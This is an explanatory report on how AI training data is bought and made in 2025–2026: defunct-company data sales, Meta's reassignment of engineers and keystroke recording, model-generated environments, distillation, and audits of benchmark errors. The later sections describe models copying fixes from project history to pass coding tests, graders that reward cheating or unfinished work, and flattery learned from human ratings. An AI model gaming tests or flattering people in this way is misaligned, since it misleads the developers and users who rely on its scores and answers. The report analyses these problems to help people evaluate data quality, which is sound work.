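财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) describes what a closed company's records might contain: an employee reports that they can't log in, engineers discuss the cause in Slack, an email gives the solution, and the code repository shows the change that fixed it. A vendor could restore the software to its state before the fix, give the model the employee's report, and test whether the login works after the model's attempt. The vendor would know the task is possible because the engineers had already fixed the problem.

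The vendor first has to rebuild the links between the report, the discussion and the code that concern the same fault. Records also show what employees did much more clearly than why they did it, which is one reason vendors still need experts.

Code is especially useful because it often comes with tests. SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public repositories and kept 21,336 as tasks, or less than 5 per cent. It accepted a task only if at least one test failed before the original programmer's change, every failing test passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just to get another private repository.

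SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, began selling their data in April 2026. It had handled over 150 deals by October, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder got about $25,000 for his company's code and expected around $15,000 more for its files and messages. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* reports that another client, the captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of records.

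Surge buys records like these to build environments. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, said that one company's Slack history could be worth more than another's chat, email and calendars combined if its conversations had more variety and depth.

Companies that are still operating get offers too. Eight days after the software company Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's chats, code, files and meeting transcripts. The founder refused. Pitches that WIRED reviewed offered other companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

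### Spirit Airlines and its employees' messages

The largest known sale of this kind followed the collapse of Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. At an auction in August, Google bid $10 million for the airline's internal data, beating Mercor's bid of $7.5 million. The sale included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages but no passenger records. 虎嗅's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026) puts the price at 1.67 cents per email or message.

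The price per message may be even lower, at about 0.4 cents. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a November court filing that put the total at about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, though other reports from that month give the smaller figures. At the usual prices, $10 million would have bought between 5,000 and 50,000 ready-made tasks, while Google still has to turn the messages into training data.

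The flight attendants' union and 121 members of Congress objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google. The union dropped its opposition on 9 November after Google agreed to exclude medical information, drug test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. Google also promised not to try to identify anyone, and accepted a review by an independent assessor the union would help choose. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

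These protections are much stronger than the original terms, under which Google would have chosen the outside firm that removed the names, but they can't entirely remove the risk that someone will be identified. Deleting every name would take away much of the records' value, because they would no longer show who asked whom for what. If each name is instead replaced with the same code throughout, the conversations still make sense, but a former colleague might recognise the payroll manager from her duties and working hours. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that copies, licences and breaches create new chances to connect such details.

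The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa thinks employers should get express consent before selling workers' data, but says no federal law bans such sales. A small start-up's employees may have no union to bargain for them, and the proceeds usually go to creditors and investors. Emails also contain information about customers and other outsiders, who had no say in the sale.

European law is stricter. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, stresses that a company in Europe can't sell data it never had the right to sell, even after it has closed. SpaceX had discussed buying customer records from failed start-ups to train its Grok models. Customer records raise a more serious problem than employees' work messages, because customers gave the company their information to obtain a service.

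### Do the skills carry over to real work?

The case for training environments is strongest in programming, where Barber and Denain report demonstrated gains from training on coding tasks. But a coding environment is often a real repository with its real tests, while a copied booking system may have different buttons, fewer errors and no impatient customers. Success in coding is therefore weaker evidence that training in simulated offices works.

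Kourabi and Patel think purchased environments did much to improve two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, and that better slides and spreadsheets come directly from this kind of training. They don't separate the effect of the training from other changes to the models.

Others in the trade are more doubtful. A founder told Barber and Denain that skills from mathematics tasks transfer less well to other work. A lab researcher complained that many vendors use AI to throw together faulty copies of websites that are useless for training. 硅星人Pro adds that even an accurate copy can't show whether a decision helped the business months later, but an engineer working inside a company can see the results.

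Foody writes that agents in real workflows stall on tasks an entry-level employee could handle. He blames a lack of practice, and he sells simulated workplaces for agents to practice in. But labs had been buying office simulations for at least a year when he wrote that, so the failures could mean that practice in simulations doesn't transfer well to real work.

In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts judged the work of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, as good as or better than a human professional's about 71 per cent of the time. The model received a clear request and the necessary documents, so the test did not measure whether it could navigate a company's software. The score also reflects all of the model's training, not just training in simulated environments.

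A direct test of whether this training carries over to real software would be to take two copies of the same model and train only one, for example in a simulated customer database. Both would then do new tasks in that simulation, in another vendor's simulation, and in a restricted account on the real product. If the trained model did better only in the first, it would have learned that simulation's quirks. It is also unclear whether real records are worth their price. MIT Technology Review found in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing them with the alternatives.

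## Labs make more of their own data, with staff and with models, 2025 and 2026

A lab that doubts a vendor's simulations, or doesn't want to pay for them, can make its own. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing" as labs built up their data teams. A lab that does the work itself avoids paying the vendor's margin, which at Mercor is about a third of the bill, and doesn't reveal to outsiders what it plans to improve. For some subjects, such as AI research, a vendor would also struggle to find anyone better qualified to write tasks than a frontier lab's own staff.

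In China, researchers do much of this work themselves. 硅星人Pro cites an insider who says nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek work on data and only a few on algorithms. A team at one of the Chinese developers may label data while it waits for its turn on the chips. Another team drew its model's abilities as a tree, with more than 20 basic skills and 80 or 90 areas of use. It added data to one branch at a time and ran experiments to see which abilities improved.

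### Meta moves its engineers to data work

Meta went furthest. In March 2026 it created a unit called Applied AI to improve its models' coding and build agents that could do much of its engineering work. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), it began transferring software engineers to the unit in April. In May it laid off 10 per cent of its workforce and moved another 7,000 people to AI projects.

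*Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit had about 6,500 people by June. It is unclear how many made training data full-time, because the unit also helps to put models into Meta's products. Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, estimates that infrastructure and product teams lost 20 to 30 per cent of their engineers to data labelling and similar work. According to Futurism's *The Grunt Work Will Continue Until Morale Improves*, staff described weekly assignments such as writing puzzles to test a model's reliability, and one called the work "soul-crushing".

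Engineers are an expensive source of labels. If each one costs Meta $400,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, an hour of their time costs $200, compared with the roughly $127 Mercor charges for an hour of an average expert's time. At $400,000 each, 6,500 engineers would cost $2.6 billion a year, about 17 times what Meta paid Surge in 2024. Saving a vendor's margin therefore can't explain the decision. Meta may have wanted secrecy, since it had just suspended its work with Mercor over the data breach. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave another reason in a June memo. He said the new roles had let Meta shrink its teams while keeping people it could move back if the cuts went too far, according to Paul (2026), in *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift*.

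The teams that lost engineers also suffered. Gergely spoke to teams whose key people had left to label data, taking their knowledge of the systems with them, and links the upheaval to a string of outages. In one security failure, anyone could take over an Instagram account by asking a chatbot to change the account's email address. The layoffs happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the transfers.

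Zuckerberg admitted in the memo that the company had made mistakes, and promised to look for new roles for the people reassigned to train models. Meta later let some of them move elsewhere in the company. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reported that by September Meta was asking members of the unit whether they wanted to be managers again. Meta has published no comparison of its models with and without the engineers' data, which would be the best test of whether the policy was worthwhile.

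### Recording how employees use their computers

Meta also tried to collect data from employees doing their normal jobs. On 21 April 2026 it told employees in the United States that software called the Model Capability Initiative would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications, and take occasional screenshots. Meta's models still had trouble with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, which a model can learn to use by imitating recordings of people using them.

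Meta said it would use the recordings only to train models, not to judge anyone's performance. More than 1,600 employees still signed a petition against the programme. In early June the company let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*.

Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, after private conversations and performance data became accessible to all its staff. A spokesperson said there was no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly. The recordings also included exchanges with colleagues in Europe, which could have interested regulators there, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn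 employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that its use of activity-monitoring data and internal AI systems singled out people on medical or family leave for the May layoffs. It is unclear from Tronco's account of the lawsuit whether that data came from the Model Capability Initiative. Even so, the case shows why a company's promise about how it will use recordings may not reassure the people it records.

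### Learning from customers

A company with a popular product can also learn from its users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is one of the developers that Barber and Denain name as able to build training tasks from user data. It described a simpler use of such data in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). The editor suggests a change to the code, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In Cursor's example, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts:

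expected reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Programmers thus accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

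No vendor can sell this kind of feedback, because it concerns the lab's own model and arrives while people are working. It also misses some problems, because a programmer may accept a change and find the bug a week later, and users seldom ask for things they already know the product does badly. Labs without a suitable product can work with a company that has one. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and think partners in such deals probably help create tasks.

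### How DeepSeek's models build environments

Staff and users can supply only a limited number of tasks, and labs increasingly have models write the rest. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* report, published in December 2025, describes how one such method works.

The process starts with a category, such as planning a trip. An AI agent gets a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run commands and search the web. It finds or invents data for that category, such as hotels, restaurants and ticket prices, and stores it in a database. Then it writes tools for using that data. One tool might list the attractions in a city, and another might look up a hotel's price.

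Next, the agent writes an easy task and two short programs, one that solves the task and one that checks the answer. The solving program can call the tools and do calculations, but it can't read the database directly, which ensures that a model can solve the task with the tools it will have in training. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent revises one or both programs until the solution passes.

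The agent then makes the task harder and updates both programs, adding tools if it needs them. One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurant bills have to stay below 350 yuan. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a lot of searching, but a program can check a plan almost instantly.

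Finally, DeepSeek had its model attempt every task 100 times and discarded the tasks it never solved. A task that the model solves 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of being kept (1 − 0.99^100), and one it solves 5 per cent of the time is almost certain to be kept. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

The filter removes impossible tasks but keeps ones that are too easy to cheat on. If the checker doesn't test whether the restaurants are open, a plan full of closed restaurants would pass, and the task would look sound. The agreement between the two programs is also weak evidence, since the same agent wrote both and may have misread the task both times. DeepSeek doesn't describe any step in which a person inspected individual tasks.

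Buying 4,417 tasks from a vendor would cost $0.9 million to $8.8 million at the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each. DeepSeek's tasks were much simpler than a copy of Slack, so a vendor might have charged less for them. DeepSeek also had to pay for computing, including for up to 100 attempts at each task.

### How much of the material came from people

These fully generated environments were a small part of DeepSeek's training tasks for agents:

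| Kind of task | Number | Source of the tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 50,275 | Models | Real search tools |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Programmers' bug reports and fixes | Real code |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Existing problems | Real code notebook |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Models | Generated by models |

Models wrote about 64 per cent of the tasks, but only 5 per cent used generated environments. The software tasks came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent installed each project and ran its tests before and after the original programmer's fix, and DeepSeek filtered the results much as SWE-rebench did. The bug, the fix and often the test therefore came from people DeepSeek had not paid.

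Moonshot AI used a different method in *Kimi K2* (2025). It collected more than 3,000 real software tools and had models generate over 20,000 others, covering areas from financial trading to robot control. Models then created thousands of agents with different sets of tools and wrote tasks for them, each with a rubric. Another model played the user, while a simulator made up the result of each command and tracked what had changed. The simulator sometimes returned an error so that the agent had to recover. A model judged each attempt against the rubric, and Moonshot trained only on the attempts that passed.

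A simulator is quick to set up because nobody has to write the software behind a tool, but it may return a result that real software never would. Moonshot therefore used real sandboxes for programming, where it could run the code against tests. A lab can avoid vendors and still depend on people. Moonshot combined human annotation with automatic checks when preparing demonstrations, and its data team wrote some of the rubrics for later training.

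### Do generated tasks work as well as human ones?

DeepSeek tested models on 50 of its general tasks, which an earlier version of its own model had generated. That version solved 12 per cent of them, and GPT-5, the best competing model tested, solved 62 per cent. DeepSeek's model could write tasks it usually failed because it built each one up gradually and could see the solution while doing so.

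DeepSeek also trained a version of its model on the general tasks alone. That version improved on three outside tests of tool use, whereas training only on code and search did not help on those tests. This is good evidence that a model can learn from generated environments. It doesn't show how they compare with environments made by experts, because DeepSeek did not train on any for comparison.

Researchers have since produced larger collections. *EnvScaler* (2026) generated 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios and programs to check the results. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000, with an average of 35 tools each. Its environments run on code and databases, so changes such as a new booking or a deleted file persist, which a simulator can't guarantee. Models trained only in these environments did better on three outside benchmarks.

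The most direct comparison with human tasks comes from programming. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, published in December 2025, researchers at Meta and several universities had one model damage a working program, write tests that expose the damage, and then try to repair the program. Automatic checks reject a bug if the tests don't behave as they should. The model gets the largest reward for creating bugs that it can fix only occasionally, so the bugs get harder as it improves.

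This training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bug reports, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The model stayed ahead of a version trained on human bug reports and tests throughout the experiment, although it practiced without any written bug reports. The method still needs working programs that people wrote. It also suits software unusually well, because a damaged program has an obvious correct state to return to, while a badly drafted contract does not.

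How a model introduces a bug also affects how useful the bug is for training. *BugPilot* (2025), from Microsoft and university researchers, asked agents to add features to programs and kept the cases where they broke something by accident. Training on 1,200 bugs, including these accidental ones, gave results about 2 per cent better than training on 3,000 bugs from other collections. Bugs introduced on purpose tend to be small and artificial, while accidental ones made during real work can affect several files.

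### Training one model on another's answers

Developers can also train a weaker model directly on a strong model's output, a method called distillation. The simplest way is to collect the strong model's answers and train the weaker model to imitate them, as the Stanford team did with Alpaca. A developer with access to the probabilities the strong model gives each possible next word can use those too. For example, the strong model might give "terminate" a 70 per cent chance of being the next word in a contract, "cancel" 25 per cent and "end" 5 per cent. These probabilities show that "cancel" would also have been reasonable, which the weaker model could not learn from a written answer that used "terminate".

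When it released R1, DeepSeek reported that a smaller model improved far more through distillation, which trains it on a stronger model's worked solutions, than through its own trial and error. Alibaba's Qwen-32B scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Another copy of Qwen-32B scored 47.0 per cent after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

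Labs use this method on their own models. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, then had them generate training examples for a single model. That model performed almost as well as the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed most of the remaining gap. A lab can therefore buy expert data for one field, train a specialist on it, and later use the specialist to teach other models without buying the data again.

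But a student model learns mostly what its teacher can already do, so the developer of the best model has no better one to copy. The student may also acquire its teacher's mistakes and hidden traits.

Legal terms also limit which models a lab can use to make training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows it, and NVIDIA could use Mixtral to write data for Nemotron because Mixtral's licence has no such restriction. A lab would need permission to train a competing model on a restricted model's output. It may also break the rules unknowingly if a vendor's workers secretly use a chatbot to write their submissions.

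The restrictions are hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which would have made Claude a free reward model. Labs can close accounts, and some hide their models' full reasoning, the part that made R1's examples so useful. But they have to show customers the answers, and competitors can still train on those.

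### Is human annotation ending?

People now supply a tiny share of the material in some kinds of training. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more, so people wrote about 0.1 per cent of the total. Silver and Sutton argue that human data is reaching its limits in mathematics, programming and science, and that future models will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. OpenAI once forecast that its spending on data would fall by more than half, which suggests that it expected something similar.

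Foody takes the opposite view, writing that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, because each advance makes it worth training them for more jobs. He counts more than 800 US occupations, each with work that nobody has yet tested models on. He adds that an agent has to know how a particular company does things, and no lab can get that from a model that has never seen the company's procedures.

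Vendors' revenues currently support Foody's view. Mercor billed 70 per cent more in half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Spending can rise even as each example needs less human input, because the remaining human work costs more. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of 67 cents each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost about $950,000. Replacing them with 5,000 expert rubrics at $2,000 each would cut the number of items from people by more than 99 per cent but raise the bill about tenfold, to $10 million.

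Higher prices don't explain all of the growth. Mercor's contractors get about two-thirds of its revenue. If they still earned an average of $85 an hour, they worked roughly 4.8 million hours in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many per month as in 2025. That is equivalent to about 4,600 full-time workers, fewer than Meta had in Applied AI. Some of this work moved to Mercor from vendors such as Scale, so hours across the market must have grown more slowly. But several of Mercor's rivals were also growing quickly, which is evidence against the idea that paid human work is already disappearing.

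It is much harder to say how long the growth will last. Mercor's estimate of 2 to 5 per cent would mean that labs need 20 to 50 times the data that exists now, but Mercor sells data, and 硅星人Pro doesn't explain how the estimate was made. A model-training team gave the same publication a more useful figure, that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model quite capable in some specialised fields. At that rate, 800 occupations would need 8 million to 80 million examples. At $200 to $2,000 each, those would cost between $1.6 billion and $160 billion, which is too wide a range to support any particular forecast.

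The total depends largely on how well skills carry over from one occupation to another. If a model that has learned to audit accounts can check insurance claims with little extra practice, labs will need far fewer than 800 separate collections. The total also depends on how much professional work a program can check. DeepSeek's agent could write thousands of planning tasks because it could turn every condition into code, which it could not have done for a negotiation judged by whether both sides still want to deal with each other a year later.

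Silver and Sutton are probably right about work whose results a computer can measure, and programming has already moved a long way in that direction. Foody's case is stronger for work where experts disagree or results take years to appear. That may not reassure the experts, because once a lawyer has written good rubrics for supply contracts, the next order may be for rubrics from another profession.

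## How often the data is wrong: audits and checks

Labs and vendors almost never publish error rates for training data, whether experts or models made it. The best figures come from rechecks of public tests, which are only indirect evidence about private data. Critics can examine a public test for years, while a training batch may have a single buyer who checks it once. But tests and training tasks are often made in the same ways, so they probably have similar faults.

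### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it isn't shown. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three assigned to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI developers widely used to measure progress.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks, so it audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked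 any fault they reported.

A fault counted as material if it made the task extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. The reviewers found such faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks, or 82:

- In 49, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the fix. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentions.
- In 26, the tests checked for things the description did not request. One task came from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one.
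- The other seven had various other faults.

OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined, or 59.4 per cent, so at least 16.4 per cent of all 500 tasks are faulty. The 59.4 per cent does not apply to the full set, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and an unfair test is one reason a model fails. 硅星人Pro calls the audit a spot check, which wrongly suggests that the 138 tasks were a random sample. The other 362 are less likely to have tests that reject correct work, since o3 kept passing them, but some may have tests that accept incorrect work.

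OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the software's later history.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from that benchmark, analysed with help from Claude. Many of the tasks' tests barely checked the requested feature. One test required a wrong answer, because the original programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" work the same way as "is one of". They later corrected the mistake, but the task still used their old tests.

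OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, as Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reported. This time the company had screened all 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the full set. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to each task, and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent of the full set. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

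The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. In training, such tests would reward the model for unfinished work.

Models can also pass a coding test without solving the problem. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied the solution from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

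### Humanity's Last Exam

Experts can get answers wrong too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that academics and other specialists wrote for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The research organisation FutureHouse used people and AI to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published literature, and found about 29 per cent of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

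The exam's organisers replied in an appendix to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), confirming that they did not expect reviewers to spend more than five minutes checking a solution. They put expert disagreement at 15.4 per cent overall and about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health. The 18 per cent figure rises to 25 per cent if one dissenting expert is enough to count as disagreement, so much of the gap between the organisers and FutureHouse may come from how each counted a bad answer. The organisers also planned a further version, HLE-Rolling.

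*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba checked all of Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Fewer than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, because some repairs changed only the explanation, and many of the unsettled questions may be sound. On text-only questions where the team had corrected the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14 to 52 per cent. Part of that rise may come from the method, since the team used models' solutions as evidence when deciding which answers were right.

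### Why hard tasks contain more errors

Selecting difficult questions for a dataset can also raise its share of wrong answers. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them, and a model can solve 80 per cent of the other 950. If a lab keeps only the questions where the model's answer differs from the expert's, it keeps 190 questions with correct expert answers and nearly all of the 50 with wrong ones. The share with wrong answers rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent (50 / 240).

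Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed. A lab that orders tasks its current model can't do applies the same filter to its training data, which is a good reason to expect similar errors there. Requiring the model to succeed at least sometimes removes many tasks with wrong reference answers, because a model will seldom match a wrong answer by accident.

### Chatbot answers sold as human work

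Data workers can also submit a chatbot's answer as their own. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that workers had used a chatbot for between 33 and 46 per cent of the 46 summaries. The estimate varies with how strictly they set their detector, and the small sample makes it more uncertain.

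For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8 per cent of respondents on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk. All respondents had approval rates above 98 per cent, so a good record on the platform was little protection.

When Xu and Malkin asked a separate group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody. That is only four fewer than in the other group, so the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but made the answers worse.

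Neither study could identify chatbot users with certainty. General-purpose detectors are unreliable, and GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with a chatbot. They therefore trained a detector for this task and compared its results with workers' keystrokes. A record of pasted text is better evidence than writing style, but workers can retype a chatbot's answer, or paste in their own answer after using a chatbot to correct the grammar.

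When cheating is rare, even a fairly good chatbot detector will wrongly flag many honest people. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of chatbot answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If 80 of 1,000 answers come from chatbots, it flags 72 of those and 46 human answers, so nearly four in ten flags are wrong. If 840 come from chatbots, only about one flag in a hundred is wrong.

Customers often act on suspected chatbot use without using automatic detection. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written answers, and 44 had noticed chatbot text. Only five of the 44 used automatic detection, but 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers.

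These studies mostly concern anonymous people doing short tasks for about a dollar. They don't show how often a lawyer does the same when their identity is verified and they could lose work that pays $85 an hour. Vendors may also be involved. 硅星人Pro mentions unconfirmed reports of experts letting their names be used on synthetic data.

### When annotators disagree

A chatbot's choice between two memos may be perfectly sensible and still be useless to a lab that paid to learn what people prefer. Harvey and colleagues call this a problem of identity, one of five sources of bad annotations that they drew from 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. Each has its own remedy. Suppose two people label the same contract clause differently:

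- Error: one of them skipped a line. The vendor can give feedback or more training.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't explain how to label a clause that does two things. Someone has to rewrite them.
- Impossibility: the clause depends on an appendix that is missing from the file. The vendor has to supply the appendix or drop the item.
- Subjectivity: they disagree about how much risk a client should accept. The lab can define acceptable risk or keep both answers.
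- Identity: one of the labels came from a chatbot. The vendor should remove that annotator's work.

Among the causes of disagreement, only error and identity are attributable to the annotator. Yet Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were unclear, new annotators will disagree too.

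Asking people to repeat some of their own work can help separate carelessness from real differences of opinion. Suppose two lawyers choose between the same 100 pairs of memos and disagree on 30. A month later, each judges the pairs again. If each lawyer changes about 30 choices, the disagreement is probably inconsistency, because two people with identical views would differ about as often as each differs from their own earlier answers. If each changes only four, the disagreement mostly reflects different views, which a majority vote would hide. The lab should then ask for their reasons, since they may also have read the instructions differently. Of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research, only 56 report a repeat test of this kind.

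High agreement between annotators can hide problems too. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues was marking sexual stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team labelled longer passages because this made agreement easier, but a remark repeated three times in a passage then counted only once. The labels therefore lost information about repetition, which matters because a claim affects listeners more when they hear it repeatedly.

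### Typical faults and ways to find them

| Kind of data | Typical faults | Why they are easy to miss | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels | Careless answers, misread instructions, hidden chatbot use | Several workers can make the same mistake | Hidden test questions, repeat judgements, typing records |
| Expert answers and rubrics | Wrong reference answers, missing criteria | Few people are qualified to check them | A second expert who solves the task without seeing the answer |
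| Test-graded tasks | Tests that reject good work or accept bad work | The scores look exact | Reading both passed and failed attempts |
| Model-made data | Tasks and answers with the same misunderstanding, too little variety | The model tends to agree with itself | A different model or a person, plus comparison with real examples |

A blind solve, in which a second expert does the task without seeing the reference answer, is good at finding wrong answers and impossible tasks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong and the second expert is right 90 per cent of the time. The second expert will disagree with nearly all of the wrong answers and with 90 of the 900 correct ones. A third expert then examines about 190 tasks instead of 1,000. The method misses mistakes that both experts make, for example because they learned the same outdated rule.

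Blind solving can take almost as long as writing the task, so a buyer may check only a sample. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen tasks are faulty, the share in the whole batch is probably between 5 and 18 per cent. That may be enough to reject the batch, but a buyer who wants to use it still has to find the other faulty tasks first.

Review by models is cheaper than review by people, and OpenAI used it to narrow down the SWE-bench Pro tasks before engineers looked at them. Its engineers still found more faults than its agents did, so a buyer that relies on agents alone will probably accept more bad tasks.

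### Trial training and its noise

None of these checks shows whether sound data will improve the model. For that, a lab can train one copy with the new batch and one without. Suppose it then gives both copies 500 new contract tasks. The copy without the batch solves 300, or 60 per cent, and the copy with it solves 315, or 63 per cent. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance differences, is:

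√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The 3-point gain is therefore no larger than the difference chance alone would typically produce. A useless batch would appear to add at least 3 points about one time in six, and a batch that really adds 3 points would appear to add nothing or do harm about as often.

The lab can learn more from the same results by comparing them task by task. Suppose the two copies get the same result on 425 tasks, the copy with the batch solves 45 that the other fails, and the other solves 30 that the copy with the batch fails. If the batch made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would happen about 5 per cent of the time, so this is much better evidence that the batch helped.

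Training also varies from run to run, partly because the order of the examples is random. If the scores of copies trained on identical data have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two such copies has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Training four copies on each version of the data and comparing the averages halves this to 0.7, but takes four times as much computing.

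The noise matters to vendors because Chinese developers now run such trials, blacklist poor suppliers and, according to 硅星人Pro, calculate the return on what they spend. If a lab ran one trial like the one above for each vendor and dropped every vendor whose batch showed no gain, it would wrongly drop about one in six of the vendors whose data really adds 3 points. Checking a sample of the tasks by hand first would help the lab tell whether the data was bad or the result was due to chance.

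## How the way data is made affects model safety

Training data can raise a model's test scores while teaching it habits the tests don't measure. Those habits depend partly on where the feedback came from. People tend to favour answers that agree with them, and automatic graders give full marks to any answer that passes their checks, even if the model cheated. Text written by one model can also change the behaviour of another model trained on it, in ways no reader could predict from the words.

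### Flattery from human ratings

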